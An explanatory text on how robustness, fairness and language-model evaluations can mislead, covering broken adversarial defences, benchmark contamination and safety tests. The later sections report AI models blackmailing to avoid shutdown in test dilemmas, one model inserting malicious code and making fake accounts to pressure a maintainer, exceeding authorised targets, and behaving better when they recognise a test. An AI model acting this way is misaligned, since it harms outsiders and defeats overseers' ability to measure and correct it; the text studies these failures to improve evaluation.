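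Because Athalye and colleagues covered a whole category of papers from one conference, they can't have chosen only the weak ones. Later re-tests had similar results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen more defences to judge whether their original tests had been adequate, and found ways around all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a newer design had very little robustness. Carlini helped write several of these papers, but anyone with the model and an altered image can check whether the model's answer is wrong.

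These were research papers, so the re-tests show how often published scores were wrong, not how often anyone came to harm.

### Standard attacks and the current leaderboard

Researchers responded by standardising the test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Combining attacks helps when they succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 40 images out of 100, and 25 of those are the same, together they succeed on 55, and the upper bound on robust accuracy falls from 60% to 45%.

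*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built its leaderboard around AutoAttack because faulty evaluations kept overestimating robustness. The leaderboard generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, since these often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. New defences could still become good at resisting AutoAttack in particular, so RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific defence, and lists the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each defence.

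| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large network trained with 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to a similar network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Network with a "neural ODE" block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

AutoAttack alone would rank MeanSparse first, but an adaptive attack moved it to second. The same happened on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, where the adaptive attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%.

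Only four of the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models lose more than one percentage point of accuracy when the best known attack replaces AutoAttack. That is reassuring, but the leaderboard can include only attacks that somebody has tried, and it excludes many of the defense designs most likely to make a standard test overstate robustness.

The top CIFAR-10 score is far above the 44.04% of an influential adversarial-training method from 2018, but the leaderboard has changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model newer than 2024 among the 186 defended models in four of the leaderboard's tables. The highest ImageNet entry was 62.12%, also for MeanSparse under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) had already reported 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters, so the leaderboard may not show the best that researchers can do.

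### The Sabre defence

Some robustness tests were still too weak to find the worst case, despite standard tests and published advice. Sabre is a defence that filters noise from an input before a classifier processes it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper describing it in 2024. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against earlier defences.

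In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this result to one line of the evaluation code. The line replaced Sabre's gradient, which an attack could have used, with a much less useful approximation. After he corrected the line, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Sabre's authors then released three further versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a small change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 4% or lower for all four versions, although Carlini had to train one of the models himself from the published code. The authors first said a rounding step missing from the original code was a necessary part of the defence. They later removed all rounding and said this version matched their experiments.

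The paper also contained results that reviewers should have questioned. Sabre's accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. The paper also reported 92.66% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. A change that large can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guess.

Sabre's developers replied that it removes natural noise along with the attack's changes, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. They accepted that the grey images would in theory defeat the model, but said no attack was guaranteed to find them. That is true, but it means the 92.66% reflects a weak attack and does not measure the model's robustness.

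Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs of a broken test:

- A search that takes many steps finds fewer errors than one that takes a single step.
- An attack with full access to the model finds fewer errors than one that sees only its answers.
- Random changes reveal errors that a guided search missed.
- Accuracy doesn't fall as the allowed changes get larger, or stays above guessing when any change is allowed.

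In each case, the more powerful test can do everything the weaker one does, so if it performs worse, something is wrong with the test. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and pictures of Sabre's results, and it identified both impossible results, although he had told it where to look. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, because a known and easy check would have exposed the failure.

A test without these signs can still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore proposes testing the attack itself by running it on a modified model that is known to make errors within the allowed range. If the attack can't find those errors, its failure to find any in the real model is little evidence of robustness.

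Fixed tests have also overstated how strong the safeguards on language models are, because attackers can keep trying new approaches after the test ends.

### When attacks of the same name disagree

An evaluator who picks a well-known attack may still use a poor implementation of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine models and two image datasets. Every attack had the same limit on the number of model queries.

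For each model, the team plotted accuracy under each attack against the size of the allowed change. They then combined these curves into one showing the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one, and 100% means the two are the same.

*AttackBench* (2024) found that APGD, an attack whose variants make up half of AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like how many times an attack restarts its search and which loss function it uses. They also found that bugs in the code stopped some attacks from running at all.

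An honest company could therefore choose a recommended attack, run it from a popular library and report a robustness score that is far too high. Even an attack with an optimality of 100% has only matched the best of those tested, so the comparison would not reveal errors that all 102 attacks missed.

### What a certificate proves

Certificates avoid this problem because they don't depend on a search. One method calculates the range of values that each layer of a network could produce under every allowed change to an image. If the correct class must still score highest, the image gets a certificate. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so many robust images don't get one.

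Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common answer. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the winning answer, no change smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses noise of 0.25 and 10,000 copies, and sets *p* low enough to be right with 99.9% confidence. If *p* is 0.9, the certified distance is 0.32. If all 10,000 copies agree, *p* is about 0.9993 and the distance is 0.80, the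 most this procedure can certify however robust the model is.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.75. Spread evenly over the image, that distance allows a change of about 3.5 in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The 3.5 isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's limit of 8, because an attacker could also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

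A proof can also describe a slightly different model from the one in use. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) recalculated certificates to allow for rounding. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 36% to at most 28%. For a network that classifies pictures of clothing, it fell by only about half a percentage point or slightly more.

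Carlini and colleagues note the more basic limit that the proofs cover only the images tested. Certifying 4,000 photographs proves nothing about the next one. The evaluator has to estimate from a sample what share of new images could be certified, and that estimate has random error and can be biased if the sample is unrepresentative.

### Robustness by class

A single robustness score can also hide weak groups, just as ordinary accuracy can. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, took 22 models from RobustBench and calculated a separate score for each class of image. Each image gets

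*g*(*x*) = √(π/2) × max(confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any other class, 0),

which they treat as a lower bound on the distance an opponent must move the image to change the answer. The class score is the average of these distances, not the share of images that are robust.

The "cat" class had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" had the lowest in the other four. One model averaged 0.126 overall, but 0.024 for dogs and 0.258 for trucks. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes. Two of the five ImageNet models scored 0.000 on at least one class, even though their overall scores were well above zero.

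The score that Shah and colleagues call certified gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate for an individual image. The formula uses only the model's confidence in its answer to the unaltered image, so two models with equal confidence get equal scores even if a tiny change would fool only one of them. The guarantee also depends on how well a separate image-generating model represents the real data. The score is therefore better evidence of differences between classes than of how much any particular image can be altered before the model gets it wrong.

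A class can score zero without any opponent if the model misclassifies its unaltered images, because *g* is zero whenever the model is wrong. Ordinary accuracy reported by class would also reveal that failure.

### Small distances and real threats

All these scores depend on a mathematical limit on how far an input may change. Critics object that real opponents don't obey such limits. A malware writer can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its job, and someone trying to fool a camera can rotate an object or cover part of it. People care whether a change leaves the right answer the same, and distance is a proxy for that.

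Mathematical closeness is an especially poor proxy for similar meaning in text. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* that words can be mathematically close because they concern the same topic, even when swapping them changes what a sentence means. They allow a substitution only if a language model judges that the original and altered sentences imply each other.

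One study altered pairs of texts that differed only in words such as "his" and "her". Sometimes a model still answered correctly for one text but changed its answer for the other. A robustness test on the first text alone would miss this failure. For other pairs, the model became wrong about both texts in the same way, which a test for equal treatment would miss. Of four language models, the one that ranked first on a combined measure ranked third for robustness and last for fairness, though the scores were close.

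Carlini and colleagues accept that tests limited to small input changes are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum. The tests are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one, because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an opponent who can make larger ones, while a model that passes may still fail against that opponent.

Resistance to small changes also has a cost. Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The leaderboard's top model scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%, and would probably score about 0% under attack, as RobustBench's undefended model does. If opponents alter a share *q* of the images, the defended model makes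 fewer mistakes overall only when

73.71*q* > 5.82(1 − *q*), or *q* > 7.3%.

If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. A photo-sorting app may never reach either threshold, but a malware detector could easily exceed both.

### Failures too rare to sample

Searching for the worst case can be useful even without an opponent, because random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use and an evaluator sees no failures in 1,000 independent trials. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

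*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

A system that passes all 1,000 trials could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. When no failures are observed, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
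| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion trials. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion uses.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If an evaluator asks 20 questions 50 times each, and the system always gives the same answer to the same question, the 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 20. The failure rate could then be as high as 14%. The trials must also resemble real use, which natural shift can prevent, and the system must not behave differently when it recognises a test.

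A guided search can find a failure that random trials would almost never reach, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show how often the system fails. A low failure rate in random trials gives little assurance when someone is trying to make the system fail. If one input in a billion gets past a malware detector, ordinary users may never encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can send it to everyone.

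## Benchmarks and safety tests for language models

A general-purpose language model answers medical questions, writes software and operates other programs, and nobody can list everything people will ask of it. Mistakes are therefore harder to define than for a malware detector, which has a single task, so developers test for broad properties such as reasoning, freedom from bias and safety. These properties are constructs, like health need, and a benchmark measures them with a limited set of questions. Many of the gaps that affect hospital and court software recur here. A language model may also have seen the questions in training, and it may detect that it is being tested.

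### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmarks support the claims people base on them by reviewing papers that introduced new ones. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 and answered the same questions about each.

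| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Chooses at least some questions because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

(The 39.3% combines 12.3% of papers that relied entirely on convenient sources with another 27.0% that relied on them partly. A later passage in the paper gives 27.0% as if it were the total.)

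About a fifth of the papers never define what they measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks measure something with a stated and widely accepted meaning.

The last row is close to what Hutchinson and colleagues found in older papers, so researchers still often compare models without error bars.

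Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. The shares in the table are therefore approximate. The review leaves out tests that companies build but don't publish at a conference, which probably include many of the safety tests they use to decide whether to release a model.

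Questions chosen for convenience can have unintended peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with because calculators are forbidden, so a model's score on AIME doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. A model needs to read, reason and calculate to solve them, so a low score doesn't show which skill is missing. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but have more doubts about using it to measure logical reasoning.

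### A bias test that can measure reading

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used test of social bias. It has 58,492 questions, and each item comes in two versions, according to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026). A typical item might describe an old man and a young man who both took a computer course, and ask which of them failed. The ambiguous version leaves out who failed, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer.

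The model chooses between the person who fits the stereotype, the other person and "unknown". For ambiguous questions, BBQ's score is

bias = *q* × (2*b* − 1),

where *q* is the share of answers that name a person and *b* is the share of those that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model always picks the stereotyped person. Three hypothetical models show what else affects the score.

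| Model | Names a person (*q*) | Fits the stereotype (*b*) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong stereotypes, careful reader | 2% | 95% | 0.018 |
| B: weak stereotypes, careless reader | 50% | 60% | 0.100 |
| C: no stereotypes, careless reader | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Model B gets more than five times model A's score because it rarely chooses "unknown" when information is missing. Model A has far stronger stereotypes, which could reappear in a task with no "unknown" option, such as writing a story.

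Researchers at Stanford University, including Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, have made this criticism of BBQ. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026) reports that they argue a biased model can pass by spotting the trick, while an unbiased model that misses it gets marked as biased. The table supports the first half of that argument, but the second half depends on the scoring rule. Model C gets a perfect 0 on the bias score but would score poorly if an evaluator counted only its correct "unknown" answers.

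The unambiguous questions offer a partial check, because a model that does badly on them has trouble reading. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) uses only the ambiguous questions, on the grounds that the others mix bias with rationality. But noticing that a text lacks an answer also takes reading skill, so the score still depends partly on reading, and that effect is harder to detect without the other questions.

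The Stanford group also studied safety tests, nearly all of which are in English. 林 reports that translating the tests can cause a model's safeguards to fail. A model that passes in English can still give dangerous answers to people who write in another language, much as a classifier that passes at one hospital can fail at another. The group uses a statistical model to separate a language model's overall safety from the difficulty of each prompt.

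### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Programming seems easier to measure than bias because a computer can run a program and check the result, but the tests it uses to check can be wrong. Such tests serve as the labels in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks on which Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of luck. Each task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies a set of automatic tests that it can't see.

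OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had helped create it in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers checking each problem, and removed faulty ones. For a new audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

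They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so it rejected correct repairs that used another name or no new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single problem, but the tests covered three.

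These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was a poor way to find the opposite fault, tests that accept a bad repair.

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a model's training data include the benchmark's questions or answers. Some models had information about the tasks that the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which alone added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the project had added this setting in about that version.

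OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce details of the original description or repair. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to their scores.

Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, so the score can look plausible even if both errors are large. Which error is more dangerous depends on the decision. A company buying a coding assistant should worry about a score that is too high. OpenAI also uses coding scores under its Preparedness Framework, which guides its safety and release decisions. In those decisions, a score that is too low could hide a dangerous ability.

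OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

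If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers picked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents picked it for 4.1%. Such tests can hide failures in the same way as a weak attack on an image classifier, because both check for too few mistakes.

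### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It has also begun giving models tasks its own employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it applies to people.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models this way in November, and none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point difference that someone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to expect.

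An index can also hide differences between kinds of benchmark. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that used the overall ranking would have picked the weaker model for its purposes.

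*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

Hand grading is also limited, because the tasks come from one organisation and its staff decide what good work looks like. An accountancy firm might rank the same models differently. Still, the comparison shows that leading a benchmark index is poor evidence that a model can do a particular job unsupervised.

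### Training on the test's own kind of case

A developer can raise a model's safety score by training it on cases very similar to those in the test, even if no test question appears in the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

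Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model only on the answers in which it behaved well. They also tried training it on conversations in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the targeted tests |
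|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons explained | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they did not do equally well on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on this held-out audit. The model trained on advice did best on it overall, though its training set had less than 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas.

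Anthropic had used the similar dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem solved. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without much reducing misalignment in general. (Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions or values.)

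The chest X-ray models that relied on a printed letter had a similar problem, because the test shared the peculiarities of the training data. Anthropic's test, by contrast, was independent of the training data at first, but training made it less so. A test that provides good evidence about one model can therefore provide poor evidence about its successor.

A separate audit revealed the problem, so measuring it was feasible. But the audit also covers a finite set of situations, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. If developers repeatedly chose training methods by their audit scores, the audit would gradually become less independent too.

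### A model that recognises the test

Language models often have clues that they are being tested, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave or a website that behaves unrealistically. A classifier that reads X-rays has no such information about whether its answer will affect a patient. If a language model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use.

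The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem while investigating an accident in its own testing. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

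| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall in attacks. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

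A short calculation shows how much recognition could hide. If a model recognises the test in a share *r* of runs, then

measured attack rate = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose the measured rate is 1% and the model never attacks when it recognises the test.

| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
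| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

More scenarios of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely but would not show which row applies. The model's written reasoning gives only a rough estimate of *r*, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can also score low because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but its reasoning mainly cited obstacles such as being unable to create an account. It might attack if those obstacles were removed, so its low score is weaker evidence of restraint than the scores of models that held back because the attack would be harmful or against the rules.

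A model that believes its target is simulated may instead attack more freely than it would in reality, and the test will then overestimate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Two safety tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's test, the rates were 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The scenarios and definitions differ, so both results may be correct, but neither supports a general claim about which model stays within its limits.

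Asking a model about its behaviour can also miss failures. In replays of the July incident, the AISI team edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. The more edits the team made, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety benchmark made up only of questions would have missed these attacks.

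### Separating recognition from better behaviour

Evaluators could separate the two explanations most directly by varying how recognisable the test is while keeping the temptation the same. They could write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and a realistic one with as few as possible, and assign them at random. The newer models' attack rate should stay low in the realistic version if training has made them safer, but rise if the improvement came from recognising the test. The experiment works only if the realistic version is harder to recognise as a test, and such versions become more difficult to write as models improve.

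Comparing the runs in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret. A model whose reasoning identifies an attack as wrong may, for that very reason, go on to mention that it could be in a test. Mentions of a test would then accompany good behaviour without causing it.

Records of real use could also help, since they contain no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary work may rarely tempt a model to misbehave as tests do, and a model can still mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

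### What a flawed benchmark can still rank

Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". They have still driven progress. In 2012, a neural network beat other methods by a wide margin on the ImageNet benchmark, which led to a surge of research on neural networks.

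That result was a ranking, and a ranking can survive errors that would ruin a measurement. If a benchmark lowers every model's score by 16 points, the scores are all wrong but the order is right. The impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified would do no harm to a ranking if every model failed them. In symbols, if model *i*'s score is its true performance *t*ᵢ plus a shared error *c* and its own error *e*ᵢ, the difference between two models is

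(*t*₁ − *t*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂),

and the shared error disappears.

But contamination, training on similar cases and recognition of the test affect some models more than others, so they belong in *e*ᵢ and can change the models' ranking. A model that has memorized 31 repairs gains 6.2 points over one that has memorized none, which is more than enough to decide first place on most leaderboards. The case for trusting rankings is therefore weaker for today's language models than it was for image classifiers that all trained on the same public photographs.

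Attempts to repair benchmarks have had mixed results. SWE-bench Verified was made to fix an earlier benchmark, and its recommended successor turned out to have many of the same faults. But OpenAI found those faults with methods that others can copy, and it reports that AI agents now make such audits easier. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret, checking for contamination and reporting uncertainty, all of which can be done before a benchmark is widely used.

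Even a corrected ranking would not be enough for some decisions. It would help a buyer choose the model that attacks outsiders less often, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often that model will attack.

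## Checking a measure before trusting its score

Laboratories test a scale with known weights before they rely on it. Benchmarks, fairness audits and attack programs are also measuring instruments, so evaluators can test them before trusting their scores. Psychologists have long had to test their measures without a known reference, because nobody can observe intelligence directly, so they collect several kinds of indirect evidence. Jacobs and Wallach adapted the psychologists' methods to fairness in computer systems, as one test of reliability and seven of validity.

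### One claim put through eight tests

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to pick out claims for fraud investigators. The agency says the model is fair both to people with irregular work, such as cleaners on short contracts, and to people with steady jobs. To check, it investigated 1,000 claimants from each group and found fraud by 100 in each. In each group, the model had flagged 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. The two groups therefore have the same selection rate (12.5%), true positive rate (80%), false positive rate (5%) and precision (64%), so the model passes all three common fairness tests.

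**Test–retest reliability** is whether a repeated measurement gives the same result when the property hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. They also describe how the UK's Universal Credit system counted income over a month that began when a person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Suppose the fraud model also adds up wages by the month, and the false positive rate is 5% for both irregular workers and others when each month starts on the 1st. If the agency starts each month on the 15th instead, the rate rises to 9% for irregular workers and stays at 5% for the others, so the equal rates depended on the choice of date.

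**Face validity** is whether the result looks plausible, which is subjective but quick to check. Benefits advisers tell the agency that their clients with irregular work face one investigation after another. The agency finds that its measure hid the repeated investigations because it counted each person once, however many times the model flagged them.

**Content validity** is whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts, and each exposes a different choice here:

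- People may dispute what the concept means. Claimants may think fairness includes a chance to explain themselves before their payments stop, but the agency defined it as equal error rates.
- The measure may include the wrong things. The agency's "fraud" label covers honest mistakes, such as a wrong date on a form.
- The parts may be combined badly. Among honest people claiming housing benefit, the model flags 8% of irregular workers and 2% of the others. For child benefit the rates are reversed. The agency pooled the two benefits, so the gaps cancelled out.

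**Convergent validity** is agreement with other sound measures of the same thing. The agency asks outside reviewers to re-examine its fraud findings using bank statements. The reviewers overturn 50 of the 100 findings against irregular workers and 10 of the 100 against people with steady jobs. The model had flagged 80% of the people they cleared.

| | Irregular work | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants, original findings | 900 | 900 |
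| Wrongly flagged | 45 (5.0%) | 45 (5.0%) |
| Honest claimants, after review | 950 | 910 |
| Wrongly flagged | 85 (8.9%) | 53 (5.8%) |

The problem was treating investigators' findings as the truth. Comparing the result with an audit based on the same findings would not have revealed this problem. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such comparisons can give a false sense of security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other risk tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime.

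A measure has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't also reflect something it isn't meant to measure. A model that flags nobody has no gap in error rates, so a small gap may only mean that the model flags few people. The agency finds that the gap is smallest in offices where the model flags the fewest claimants. It had tested only the current threshold. At the lower threshold it plans to use next year, the false positive rates are 14% and 9%.

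A measure has **predictive validity** if it predicts related facts that did not go into it. Comparing cost-based risk scores with patients' chronic conditions exposed the bias in the hospital software, and Jacobs and Wallach classify that comparison as a check of predictive validity. If the fraud model is fair, the two groups should win complaints against the agency at similar rates. A year later, irregular workers have won three times as many. They might complain more readily, but the agency also finds that its test claims all came from the summer, when seasonal workers have regular hours.

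**Hypothesis validity** is whether the measure supports what people already have good reason to believe. The agency deliberately builds a faulty model that treats weekly wages as monthly, which should be unfair to people paid weekly. The gap stays at zero because the agency grouped claimants by type of contract, and both groups have the same share of people paid weekly.

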